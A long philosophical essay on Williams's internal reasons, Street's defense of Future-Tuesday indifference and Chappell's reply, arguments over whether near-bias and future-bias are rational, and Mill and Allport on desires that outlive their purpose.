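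Williams thought it a merit of his view that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". But this makes his case against external reasons harder to assess. Finlay reports Rachel Cohon's objection that we need a definite idea of what counts as rational deliberation before we can judge whether a person's motives limit the conclusions it can reach. We can be confident that Owen has no reason to enlist in the army only if we are strict about what counts, because if inspiration sometimes does, sound deliberation might lead him to enlist.

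None of this requires people to think about their own motives when they deliberate. Queloz discusses someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration. She treats this as a reason, but not because she has noticed a concern for equality in herself, which would be strangely self-absorbed. Part of having that concern is being ready to see other people's needs as reasons. Queloz compares this with eyesight, since we need our eyes to see but don't see them when we look at things. This explains how a terminal desire could depend on a person's motives even though its object simply seems to her worth pursuing.

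### Korsgaard on what reason requires

Christine Korsgaard thinks Williams draws the wrong conclusion from the fact that some people remain unmoved. *Skepticism about practical reason* (Korsgaard 1986) distinguishes doubts about whether pure reason can motivate anyone from doubts about its content, meaning whether it provides any guidance about what to do. She argues that doubts about motivation always depend on doubts about content.

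Suppose reason did require everyone to respect other people's capacity for choice. If the nasty husband learned of this requirement and remained unmoved, we could say that he was not fully rational. His indifference would not show that the requirement was unreal, just as rejecting a valid proof does not show that the proof is faulty. We could use him as evidence that reason can't motivate only if we had already assumed that reason doesn't require such respect.

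Korsgaard accepts that reasons must be able to motivate rational people. Finlay quotes her as saying that if pure reason can move us, then whatever in us makes this possible will be part of the motivational set. Williams later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with her on this point. If all agents have a capacity that, used properly, would lead them to respect one another, then everyone has an internal reason to do so.

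Korsgaard seems right that we can't rule out rationally required ends by pointing to people who lack them, but she still has to show that there are some. Her argument that anyone who values an end must value rational choice relies on several steps that a Humean or Parfit would reject. Williams said that people who think morality is built into rational deliberation "cannot get that conclusion for nothing", and he could say the same about any terminal desire that everyone is supposed to have.

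### McDowell on conversion

John McDowell thinks there may be external reasons that no sound deliberation would bring a person to recognize. As Finlay describes McDowell's objection, becoming a person who responds well to reasons might take a conversion rather than reasoning. Someone with no feeling for other people's suffering might be unable to argue himself into caring, but might come to care after an illness or a friendship. McDowell can say that he had a reason to care all along.

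McDowell can accept Williams's starting point that people must be able to act for their reasons, because the man could act for this reason after his conversion. Sobel reads McDowell this way. McDowell denies only that the man must be able to reach the reason by deliberating from his current motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), McDowell ties a person's reasons to what would move her if she were ideally virtuous.

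Williams replied that a statement about someone's reasons should tell us something specific to that person. If we say only that a virtuous person in Owen's position would enlist, we are applying to Owen a general judgment about how people should be. But this reply assumes that such a judgment cannot tell us what reasons Owen has, which McDowell denies. Doctors often make general claims about what people need, and these apply to a particular patient whether or not he cares about his health.

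The harder problem for McDowell is distinguishing good conversions from bad ones. Owen's family might send him to a military school, and he might come home enthusiastic about the regiment, convinced that he had discovered what his ancestors saw in it. McDowell needs to say that the man who came to care about suffering saw something real, while Owen was only indoctrinated. To say this, he needs a view about what is worth caring about, which he can't get from the fact that both men changed their minds.

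McDowell doesn't need to say that people are irrational before they convert. Finlay lists him among the critics who accept Williams's narrow account of rationality and connect responding to reasons with virtue. Williams agreed with McDowell that it had been a mistake to put so much emphasis on the word "irrational". So even if McDowell is right about external reasons, someone with a bad terminal desire may fail to see a reason without being irrational.

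### Parfit on two concepts of a reason

Williams had asked what exactly Owen would come to believe if he became convinced that he had a reason to enlist. Parfit replies that he and Williams use different concepts of a reason. Williams takes a statement about a person's reasons to be partly about that person's psychology, while Parfit takes it to mean that some fact counts in favor of an action. Finlay cites Parfit as one of many philosophers who deny that anyone can give an informative analysis of beliefs about reasons in other terms.

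In *Normativity*, Parfit makes a similar charge against the philosopher R. M. Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's had read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare got him to agree that when we say something matters, we are expressing our concern about it. Since the young man was concerned about several things, Hare argued, he couldn't think that nothing mattered. Parfit believes Hare doesn't understand one use of "matters". Hare never told his guest that some things, such as suffering, really do matter, because he didn't think anyone could truly say this. Parfit could similarly say that we can learn what Owen would want after deliberating without learning whether anything counts in favor of his joining the army.

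This reply deals well with one of Williams's arguments. Williams pointed out that even people who believe in external reasons would probably think the Wingraves were mistaken about Owen. But the Wingraves surely didn't mean that rational deliberation would make Owen want to enlist, so it is hard to see what their claim has in common with supposedly true external reason statements. Parfit can easily answer that they meant the family's history counted in favor of enlisting, and that they were wrong because it didn't.

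If Williams and Parfit do mean different things, however, each could be right in his own sense. The nasty husband could have no reason to change in Williams's sense, while his wife's unhappiness gave him a strong one in Parfit's. They would still disagree about whether anything ever counts in favor of an action in Parfit's sense. Williams found external reason statements very unclear when separated from anything the person might come to want, and Hare said he had never met anyone who understood what "the objectivity of values" meant. Parfit can't remove this doubt by defining his concept, since he thinks nobody can define it in other terms. He has to rely on cases like future agony, where most people feel sure that something counts against an action whatever the person wants.

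### What an outsider can say

Suppose someone has a terminal desire that rests on no false belief and conflicts with nothing else in her motivational set. An outsider can still try to change what she wants by describing what satisfying the desire would be like, in case she has never pictured it clearly, or by showing her something she might come to care about more. Williams counts such persuasion as an aid to deliberation, so if it would work because she would see her end more clearly, she may already have a reason to change.

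The outsider might also tell her that she has a reason, hoping that saying so will make it true. Queloz describes how Miranda Fricker developed this idea, which came from Williams. If the nasty husband wants his brother's respect, then hearing from his brother that he has every reason to treat his wife better might make him start to care about how he treats her. But this works only if the husband has some more general motive for his brother to appeal to; if he cared about nobody's opinion, he would learn only that his brother disapproved.

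Kate Manne proposes that a person's reasons are the considerations that an ideal adviser would be apt to mention when reasoning with her. Brunero explains that this adviser is well informed, reasons well, wishes her well, and is the person best able to get through to her. Manne infers that if she would still not recognize a consideration as a reason after talking with this adviser, it isn't a reason for her. Brunero finds none of the recent arguments for internal reasons sufficient, including Manne's. Her proposal does explain why there may be no point in continuing to argue with the husband. But it is hard to see why his wife's unhappiness should stop being a reason for him to change just because nobody can get through to him.

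Williams thinks that if persuasion fails, the outsider can still call the husband cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or say that things would be better if he changed. These criticisms can be true whatever the husband wants. Williams objects only when the outsider adds that the husband is irrational, a charge he calls "bluff". He thinks the fault of egoists is not usually irrationality. Parfit would add that the husband has a reason to change, but hearing this won't move him any more than hearing that he is cruel.

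An outsader has much less to say to the woman who wants to turn on faucets for its own sake. If she wastes no water and it doesn't make her late, she isn't being cruel, selfish or imprudent. He could ask her to think about what turning on a faucet is like, and she might lose interest. If she didn't, and nothing else she cared about gave her a reason to stop, Williams would have no grounds for saying she had one, though Parfit might still call her desire a poor whim.

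## Whether Future-Tuesday indifference is irrational once imagined in detail

Parfit's example works because the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays strikes most readers as irrational from a very short description. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this impression weakens once we imagine the man in detail. She defends him as one of several "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly.

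Street's theory, which she calls Humean constructivism, gives her a reason to defend such people. As *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains, she thinks an agent's reasons are whatever follows from the agent's own judgments about reasons, given the facts. If a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and only a plane can get her there in time, then she has a reason to take a plane even if this hasn't occurred to her. The only standard for correcting one of her judgments is the rest of them. So if a man judges consistently that his pain gives him reasons on every day except Tuesday, he makes no mistake about his reasons. Unlike Hubin, Street starts from judgments about reasons rather than desires, but she agrees with him that no value is compulsory for every agent.

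### Two ways to fill in the story

Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* describes Street's two versions of the man. In the first, the man is indifferent only to future Tuesdays. When Tuesday begins, his concern returns and he regrets having booked an agonizing operation for that day. His earlier selves have in effect arranged for his Tuesday self to suffer so that his later selves avoid some lesser pain, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement. Parfit's description fits this version, since his man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him once it is Tuesday.

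A Humean can find fault with this man without claiming anything about how bad pain is. Suppose he pays a deposit on Monday for the painful operation, then pays a fee on Tuesday morning to exchange it for the milder one on Wednesday. He could have booked the milder operation at the start and kept the money. But he might foresee this and arrange on Monday that nobody will let him cancel. He would then waste no money, but he would go through the agony. Most readers would find this at least as irrational, so the waste can't be their main objection.

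They may be objecting to something other than irrationality. Chappell points out that the Tuesday self won't endorse or carry out the earlier plans, so it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body for the day. Perhaps we are troubled because the man on Monday inflicts suffering on someone who doesn't consent to it. The comparison to a new agent is limited, because on Tuesday the man still has his memories, his friends and his plans for the weekend. But if we take it seriously, it is also a problem for Sobel's principle, which relies on a person's later concerns being her own.

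In Street's second version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain before it happens, while he feels it, and afterwards. Street calls him Indy and imagines that some bizarre evolutionary history gave him a regular psychological cycle. During certain periods, which happen to fall on Tuesdays, he is detached from his pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but stays calm, so he may not suffer in the ordinary way. If Indy books the operation for Tuesday, he can expect to get through it without distress.

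This suggests why the man seems more irrational in a brief sketch than in a full description. When we hear only that someone doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays, we picture an ordinary patient, terrified and begging the surgeon to stop, who could easily have avoided the pain but didn't bother. We have given him our own reaction to pain, which doesn't fit his indifference. Once we imagine that he remains indifferent during the operation, we no longer picture him terrified or begging, and his choice is much easier to understand.

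### A man who cares about the word "Tuesday"

Chappell doubts that Indy really has Future-Tuesday indifference. Indy prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, which is a fairly ordinary preference, and for him those times happen to be Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon where he couldn't tell what day it was, he could notice one morning that he no longer minded his pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His indifference to the pain therefore doesn't depend on any belief about what day it is. He experiences pain differently on Tuesdays, and his preferences may be responding to that difference rather than to the date.

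To test whether the date alone could matter, we have to keep everything else the same, so Chappell imagines a third man whose psychology is uniform throughout the week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. In the dungeon, he couldn't work out the day from his own feelings and would have to ask a guard before he knew whether to care. If the guard told him on a Tuesday that it was Wednesday, his pain would feel as agonizing as on any other day.

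Chappell then offers a choice between two options:

1. On Tuesday, a machine will give the man the complete experience of intense suffering. The people running it may first brainwash him into thinking that it is Wednesday, or find some other way to stop him from detaching himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

Suppose the intense suffering has a value of 10 and the moderate suffering a value of 4. Without the machine, Indy and Chappell's man would both choose a pain of 10 on Tuesday over a pain of 4 on Wednesday. Both would count the Tuesday pain as 0, Indy because he will be calm and Chappell's man because of the date. With the machine, Chappell's man still counts the Tuesday pain as 0 and chooses it, because the day will in fact be a Tuesday whatever he believes at the time. But Indy can't rely on being calm, so if he wants to suffer as little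 as possible, he should count the Tuesday pain as 10 and choose the pain of 4.

Chappell thinks this creates a dilemma for Street. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he is being sensible, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and just had an unusual ability not to suffer on them. If he chooses Tuesday, his indifference is genuine, but we can no longer defend him by saying that he will be calm. Chappell concludes that real Future-Tuesday indifference seems as irrational as ever.

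### What a Humean can still say

The first half of the dilemma does not undermine the Humean view itself. If Indy picks Wednesday, he is an ordinary person with an unusual constitution, and neither side has reason to criticize him. But Street loses her example of a man who is truly indifferent to Tuesdays and still seems reasonable. A Humean then has to decide what to say about Chappell's man, who picks Tuesday.

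One possible response is that we don't know enough about the third man. One reader who commented on Chappell's post agreed that the man seemed irrational, but worried that this reaction relied on details the reader was filling in because the story left them open. Indy's evolutionary history gives us some idea of how he works, but nothing comparable explains why anyone would care so much about the name of a day. If we suppose that the third man is superstitious about Tuesdays, he has a false belief, and if Tuesdays feel different to him, his case becomes the same as Indy's.

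A Humean who follows Hubin can't rely much on this complaint, because Hubin dismissed a similar one about Scarlet and her saucer of mud. We know exactly what Chappell's man wants and can predict what he will choose, so our puzzlement about him is no reason to disregard his case.

A Humean who accepts Sobel's principle has a better response. While the machine is running, the man will desperately want it to stop. If this gives him a reason on Tuesday to escape the pain, then by Sobel's principle he already has a reason to choose Wednesday. But he will mind the pain only because he has a false belief about what day it is. A subjectivist might compare him with Williams's man who takes petrol for gin, and say that he has no reason to escape, since he wouldn't care about the pain if he knew it was Tuesday. There would then be no later reason to transfer back to the time of his choice.

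Sobel could reply that the false belief only causes the man to hate the sensation. He hates how it feels, and he would learn nothing new about that by learning the date. This seems right, but it means the subjectivist must trust the man's reaction to the pain over his considered opinion that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter.

Humeans who think that only present desires give reasons can't say any of this. They have to accept that the man has most reason to choose the intense suffering, because he now prefers it, fully knowing what will happen. They can call his values terrible and say they would never want to share them. They can also point out that when we imagine being in the machine, we bring our own horror of pain, which he doesn't share when he chooses. But he knows he will share that horror on Tuesday. He will then lack the calm that made Indy's choice easy to accept, at the only time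 it would help him.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

Street also defends the consistency of an eccentric who hurts other people, the ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula values torturing people for fun, and this value fits perfectly with all his other values and beliefs. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discusses him in connection with Street's response to the legal theorist Ronald Dworkin. Kantians think no such agent could exist, because being an agent requires certain values, such as respect for human dignity. Humeans think he could exist and could have a reason to torture. Realists, who hold that moral values don't depend on anyone's attitudes, think he could exist but would act wrongly. Dworkin argued that only realism can support our conviction that torture is always and everywhere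 wrong.

Street replies in part that actual people are very unlikely to meet the conditions. Caligula's beliefs and values have to be in complete harmony, and her account of conflicting judgments helps to show how demanding this is. In her example, someone judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgment about her health normally prevails because it supports, and is supported by, many more of her other judgments about what she has reason to do. A real torturer may likewise have commitments that are deeper than his cruelty, such as loyalty to a friend whom it would horrify, and then Street can say that he is wrong by his own standards.

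Even if coherent Caligulas are rare, Street's theory could still be wrong about them. Her claim is about what reasons are, so it has to hold for every possible agent. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* makes this point about a different case, in which someone judges both that she ought to choose soup over salad and that she ought to choose salad over soup. The paper argues that, on her own view, Street can't dismiss such cases even if they are merely possible. By the same reasoning, she can't dismiss a coherent Caligula on the grounds that he is merely possible.

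Street also expects that Caligula's reasons would seem less counterintuitive if we could imagine him in full, vivid detail. She made the same argument about Indy, but it is less convincing here. The details about Indy helped because they removed the suffering, but Caligula's victims suffer just as much whatever we learn about his mind. Perhaps we could come to see him as something like a predator from another planet and find it natural to say that he has his own reasons for what he does, but we would not find the torture any easier to accept.

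Her remaining replies are about what the rest of us may do. Caligula's having a reason to torture doesn't give anyone else a reason to approve, so we can still criticize and condemn him, and would be within our rights to stop him. A commenter on a post announcing Chappell's *Knowing What Matters (draft)* (2011) suggested a reading of Street that makes sense of this. On this reading, the judgments that survive a person's own scrutiny determine reasons only for that person. Our judgment that we have every reason to lock Caligula up is true if it fits with the rest of what we value.

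On Street's view, Caligula could judge just as truly that he has every reason to escape and start again. We can call him cruel, but we can't say that he has overlooked anything. A realist thinks he has overlooked the fact that his victims' pain counts against what he does. But describing him this way wouldn't protect anyone else from him, and it would move him no more than Street's description does.

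It is also unclear whether a realist should call Caligula irrational. Even Parfit doesn't count indifference to other people as irrational in itself, and our horror at Caligula is mostly moral. The man who ignores Tuesdays hurts only himself, so his case is a cleaner test of whether a pattern of concern can be irrational. Street's replies about condemnation don't help much with him, because there is nobody else to protect. A friend who saw him screaming in Chappell's machine would probably want to switch it off, and Street can say that the friend has good reason to do so, but not that the man had any reason to refuse.

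### How far to trust intuitions about strange minds

These examples require us to judge people unlike anyone we have met. Our judgments could go wrong because we fail to imagine what the example stipulates, as when we picture Indy in distress, or because we imagine it correctly but react in a way that has nothing to do with the truth.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) supports the second worry by arguing that evolutionary forces have tremendously influenced the content of human evaluative attitudes. Animals that ignored serious pain one day in seven would presumably have left fewer descendants, so we should expect to find such indifference absurd whether or not it violates any standard of reason. Street challenges realists to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths about value they believe in. If they can't, the strength of our reaction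 to the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is poor evidence that he has missed such a truth.

Despite this argument, the reaction is still useful evidence, even for Street. On her theory, our reasons depend on what we value, and a strong reaction to the thought of needless agony is good evidence of what we value. It is therefore evidence of what we have reason to avoid, though not of what someone with different values has reason to avoid.

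But many people also have views about what reasons they would have if their values changed. Suppose you learned that from next month you would be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and that this attitude would fit perfectly with the rest of your values. You would probably still think that you would have a reason next month to avoid agony on a Tuesday. Chappell uses a judgment like this to argue that constructivism defeats itself. Someone may judge that she always has reason to avoid pain, even in circumstances where she would judge otherwise and that judgment would survive scrutiny. If her present judgment also survives scrutiny, constructivism implies that it is true. But constructivism also implies that she would have no reason to avoid pain in those other circumstances, which contradicts her present judgment.

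Street has to deny that the present judgment would survive scrutiny. As *Objectivity and Truth* explains, she thinks people can step back from their values and ask where those values came from. People who do this will realize that evolution shaped their conviction about pain, and will find no good explanation of how evolution could have led them to a truth that holds whatever anyone thinks. They should then give up the claim that pain would matter even if they stopped caring about it, though they can go on caring about it.

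Chappell rejects this last step. In *Knowing What Matters (draft)* he argues that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge wherever that psychology came from, even if they can't show that it is more reliable than the alternatives. If he is right, we might simply know that agony on a Tuesday is worth avoiding. But the man in the machine could say the same about his own psychology. Chappell can answer that the man would be wrong, but this answer relies on the judgment about agony that Street questions. A confident realist can therefore keep the intuition despite the Darwinian argument, though the intuition gives a Humean who doubts it no independent reason to change her mind.

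Changing the details of an example can still show what our reaction depends on. The man's choice seems much less irrational if he will be calm on Tuesday, and seems irrational again once the machine takes away his calm. Suppose Chappell's man would also rather have a biscuit on Wednesday than an excellent dinner on Tuesday, because he doesn't care about pleasures on Tuesdays either. He draws the same arbitrary line, but with less at stake he seems silly or peculiar more than seriously irrational. Our reaction to the original example therefore seems to depend much more on the agony than on the arbitrary line, which is a problem for a rationalist who hopes to show that arbitrariness is a serious fault by itself.

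## Whether ordinary time preferences are equally arbitrary

The man who ignores Tuesdays treats a pain differently because of when it occurs rather than how it feels. Most people also care when their pains and pleasures occur. If an arbitrary distinction is enough to make a terminal preference irrational, theirs may be irrational too.

### Bias towards the near and bias towards the future

A person has a bias towards the near, or near-bias, if she cares less about a pleasure or pain merely because it is further in the future. She has a bias towards the future, or future-bias, if she cares less about a pleasure or pain merely because it is past. Someone who takes a small reward now because she doubts that a larger one will ever arrive has neither bias, since she is responding to the odds.

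Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, gives the example of removing a plaster from his leg. Five minutes beforehand, he decides to rip it off, preferring a moment's agony to the long discomfort of easing it off hair by hair. When the moment comes, he changes his mind. This bias towards the near can conflict with the bias towards the future. On his tenth birthday, Parfit decided always to eat the marzipan last, and he attributes this apparent patience to a wish to keep pleasures ahead of him.

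The obvious objection to near-bias is that a distant pain will hurt just as much when it comes. Parfit thinks this is an excellent argument, but that a defender of self-interest can't use it. A stranger's pain also hurts just as much as mine, and if I may care less about it because of whose it is, then preferences needn't respond only to what a pain is like. A defender of self-interest who objects to near-bias therefore has to claim that whose pain it is gives a reason for caring more or less about it, but that its timing does not.

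Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, follows the philosopher Meghan Sullivan in calling a difference between two things arbitrary if it provides no reason to prefer one to the other. People who prefer chocolate to vanilla aren't being arbitrary, because they like the taste of chocolate more. But we can't apply this definition to time preferences until we know whether timing ever gives us reasons.

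### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. He can't have an anesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon, and afterwards a drug removes patients' memories of the last few hours. His nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which of them he is. Either he had his operation yesterday and suffered for ten hours, or he will have it later today and suffer for one hour. While she checks, he hopes that he has already suffered for ten hours.

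Most people who imagine themselves in the patient's place hope for the same thing, because the ten hours are over and the single hour is still to come. Nobody can remember a future pain, so to make the comparison fair, Parfit includes the drug that makes the patient forget the past one. The patient then has only a belief about each pain and some idea of how awful it would be. Parfit also describes a version without the drug, in which the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and is finished, or he suffered for two and has another hour to come. He still hopes it was five hours, although the alternative is only three in total.

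Most of us would prefer a life with more pain in it if the pain were past rather than future. Anyone who condemns the man who ignores Tuesdays because his concern for pain depends on when it occurs must condemn this preference too, find a reason for caring more about future pain than past pain, or give up the principle that such concern shouldn't depend on timing.

Some philosophers condemn this bias toward the future. *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, distinguishes feelings from preferences. It makes sense to feel relieved that a pain is over, just as it does to feel excited when the lights go down in a theater. But in the comments, the blogger adds that if we could choose between the two operations, by prayer or time travel, it would be irrational to choose the longer one. Parfit thinks that most of us undoubtedly would choose it.

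David Brink has argued that future-bias is selective. Dougherty (2015) reports in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* that Brink might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past, and that Brink notes we don't mind whether the pains of people far away are past or future. This suggests that we didn't arrive at the bias by reasoning. But we could remove the inconsistency by extending the bias instead of dropping it, as Caspar Hare thinks we should for other people's pains.

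### Looking for a relevant difference

A natural defense of future-bias is that we can affect the future but not the past. Parfit replies that a prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon, and can do nothing about it, doesn't regard the torture as if it were already over. Experiments give some support to both sides. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips 2021) reports that Latham and colleagues found that people discount the past partly because they think it is irrelevant to action, but remain future-biased even when they suppose they could affect the past.

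Other defenders appeal to theories of time on which the difference between past and future is real, and not just a matter of which events come earlier or later. Podgorski objects that most of these theories don't explain why the future should matter more. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past exists and the future doesn't, we should apparently care more about past pains. Time travel creates another problem. Suppose a patient can have a one-hour operation tomorrow, or travel to the Middle Ages and have a two-hour operation there. The longer operation would take place in the distant past, but she would be foolish to choose it, because she would still have to go through it. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* also uses such cases to argue that the structure of time doesn't make future-bias permissible, even if something else does.

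These cases suggest that we care about what we have yet to experience, whatever its date. Podgorski considers the proposal that my future self's welfare matters more because his experiences depend on mine, while mine don't depend on his, but sees no reason why this should make a difference. My students' beliefs depend on mine, and mine depend on my teachers', but that doesn't give me a reason to favor my students over my teachers.

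A different defense of near-bias is that our memories, values and character connect us less closely to our distant selves. Podgorski tests this with a patient, Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and also a pill that will change his personality and remove his memories for a day. The operation will take one hour if he has it before the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. If weaker connections justified caring less, Jekyll would have some reason to choose the longer operation, but it seems clear that he should choose the shorter one.

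### A foreseeable loss

Critics can avoid these questions about reasons by arguing that time-biased people predictably make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. Podgorski gives an example of near-bias in which someone, on Monday, discounts Tuesday's pleasures by 50 percent compared with Monday's, and Wednesday's by 33 percent compared with Tuesday's. She would pay a small fee to exchange six units of pleasure on Tuesday for ten on Wednesday. If on Tuesday she discounts the next day's pleasures by 50 percent, she will pay another fee to reverse the trade. Callender (2022) explains in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that a person avoids such reversals if she discounts by the same percentage over equal periods of time. Economists often accept this form of near-bias as rational.

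*On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) describes how future-bias can lead to a loss when a person is also risk-averse, meaning that she will accept slightly more pain on average to make the worst outcome less bad. Future-bias alone seems safe from this argument, because nobody can choose to move a pain into the past. In the paper's example, a patient learns on Monday that she will have one of two courses of surgery, and thinks them equally likely. The early course involves four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course involves three on Thursday. She will forget each operation for several days afterwards.

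1. On Monday, all the pain is in the future, so the early course is worse. Someone offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. She takes it, because it narrows the gap between the outcomes by an hour and costs her only one minute on average.
2. On Wednesday, she can't remember whether she has had an operation. She now thinks the late course is worse, because it would leave more pain to come. A second pill will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes if she is on the late one. She takes this too, because it reduces her risk for nothing.

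Her total pain, in minutes, is then:

| | No pills | First pill only | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | 300 | 271 | 301 |
| Late course | 180 | 211 | 181 |

Either way, she suffers for an extra minute and gains nothing. Dougherty adds that she would take both pills even if she knew all along that she would be offered them.

One reply is that her attitude to risk may be at fault. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) accepts that it is irrational to combine future-bias with strong risk aversion, but questions whether it follows that future-bias is impermissible. Podgorski constructs a similar loss that doesn't depend on risk aversion, but this version needs a time machine. It adapts a case of Christian Tarsney's in which a prisoner's choice today determines how many electric shocks he received last week.

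Another reply is that people can lose out in this way whenever their preferences change. A woman might pay to advance her career when she is young, then pay again to undo the effects once she has a family and cares more about it. Few of us would call her irrational. Podgorski also reports the objection that such a loss is a sign of irrationality only if there is some one time at which the person controls all the choices that lead to it. On Monday, the patient can't decide what she will do on Wednesday. Given these replies, the argument doesn't seem to show that future-bias is irrational by itself.

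Dougherty later offered examples that don't depend on risk aversion or unusual pills. Victoria cares as much about one hour of future pain as about five hours of past pain. On Saturday, she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing trash from a riverbank would count as doing her bit. By Sunday evening, she has finished the work, and those five hours matter to her only as much as one future hour would, so she wonders whether she has done enough. It would be silly for her to go back to work. But she can care less about her past discomfort without believing that she made a smaller sacrifice, and the size of the sacrifice determines whether she has done her bit.

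### Phillips on whether we can assess future-bias at all

Phillips argues that future-bias is neither rational nor irrational, because we can assess a preference as rational or irrational only if the person could, at least in principle, represent both alternatives adequately and compare their value on that basis. To represent a pleasure or pain adequately, she must imagine it from the inside, which means imagining it as happening now. But a future-biased person prefers one experience because the other is past, so she must also represent the other as past, and she cannot coherently represent the same experience as both past and happening now.

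In one of Phillips's examples, a magician offers you either a wonderful vacation in your past or a fairly pleasant one in your future. Comparing the two lives as wholes leaves out which vacation is past. But if you imagine having already taken the better vacation, you are likely to imagine only a faint memory of it rather than the vacation the magician offered.

The weak point is the requirement of a single representation. You could imagine the vacation as present to judge how enjoyable it was, and then bear in mind that it is over. We seem to do something similar when we dread a dentist appointment, imagining the drill as if we could feel it now while knowing that the appointment is next week. Phillips admits that the best response may be to reject the condition on rational criticism, and this seems more plausible than denying that anyone could assess the hospital patient's hope.

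Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't exempt the man who ignores Tuesdays from criticism. Phillips thinks we can still criticize near-bias if we define it by what people do, since a near-biased person can act to bring about the nearer experience. The man likewise acts on his indifference when he books the more painful operation.

### How common these preferences are

Phillips summarizes experiments in which Greene and colleagues asked people to choose between past and future experiences. When the experiences were equal, people preferred pains to be past and pleasures to be future. They also preferred ten bad experiences in the past to one in the future. But most did not choose one favorite meal in the future over ten in the past. Callender cites work by Lee and colleagues that also found future-bias weaker than philosophers often assume.

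Near-bias is harder to measure. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, Mischel and colleagues told children they could eat one marshmallow now or wait fifteen minutes for two. Many people have treated the children who didn't wait as near-biased, but Phillips notes later research suggesting that some, often from poorer homes, may have doubted they would get the second marshmallow.

Podgorski allows that we might presume a widely shared disposition to be rational until we find a reason to doubt it. But this presumption is easy to defeat, because people share many bad habits of reasoning. Brink suggests that evolution may have given us future-bias even if the bias is irrational, just as Street argued that evolution has shaped our evaluative attitudes in general.

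### The verdict on the man who ignores Tuesdays

The man singles out one day of the week, and his attitude to that day's pain changes when the day arrives. Podgorski separates these features by imagining Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than on other days, whether those Mondays are past, present or future. Garfield would rather have an operation on Tuesday without an anesthetic than on Monday with one. Because his preferences don't shift as time passes, nobody can get him to pay for a trade and then pay to reverse it. The argument from foreseeable loss therefore applies to many ordinary impatient people but not to Garfield, who seems much stranger than they do.

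Podgorski suggests that the case against every kind of time bias depends on whether we can show that a preference like Garfield's is arbitrary. A Humean can treat Garfield, the man who ignores Tuesdays and the patient in the hospital alike, and say that none of them is irrational just because of what he cares about. A rationalist who wants to criticize the man who ignores Tuesdays but not the patient has to say that we have a reason to care more about future pain and no reason to care less about pain on Tuesdays. He can't say that it is always irrational to care about when a pain occurs.

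The rationalist may be unable to explain why it matters that a pain is still to come, but many people find this as obvious as the claim that agony is bad. If he relies on this claim about future pain, he can still condemn the man for choosing a worse future pain than he needs to have. He will also find it hard to excuse near-bias, because a pain next year is still to come just as much as a pain tomorrow.

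## Whether a desire that outlives its purpose rests on a false belief

Parfit stipulates that the man who ignores Tuesdays has no false beliefs about them, but Hubin doesn't stipulate this about the woman who wants to turn on faucets for its own sake. If she still has a mistaken belief about what faucets will do for her, we can criticize her for it without deciding whether a terminal desire can be irrational in itself.

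### The miser and the retired sailor

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it will buy, but they come to associate it with those things, and many end up wanting it for its own sake. Such people, usually called misers, may want to possess money more than they want to use it, and their desire for it may keep growing while they lose interest in the things they could buy.

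Misers are a problem for Mill, who thought that people desire only happiness. He answered that for a miser money has become a part of happiness instead of a means to it. G. E. Moore, in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, called this a glaring contradiction, since Mill admits that people want money for itself while arguing that they want only pleasure. Mill also calls such acquired objects of desire "sources of pleasure", which is easier to defend. But if a miser wants his money only for the pleasure of having it, he doesn't want it for its own sake.

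Mill says that such a person "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy" by possessing money. A miser who expects joy from a larger hoard, but would get none, has a false belief. But if his hoard does make him happy, he is right to think so, even though he has forgotten what money is for.

Mill approved of our capacity to form such desires and thought life would be a poor thing without it. People come to love virtue for its own sake in the same way, and he wanted them to cultivate that love as strongly as possible. He tolerated the love of money, power and fame up to the point where it harms the general happiness. So he judged these desires by their effects rather than by how people acquired them.

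The psychologist Gordon Allport made this process central to his theory of personality. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves. He was opposing psychologists who traced every adult interest to a few instincts. In one of his examples, a man who went to sea to earn a living is now a wealthy banker but still longs for the sea. In another, a good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards cost him money. Allport called any remaining bond between such a motive and its origin "historical, not functional".

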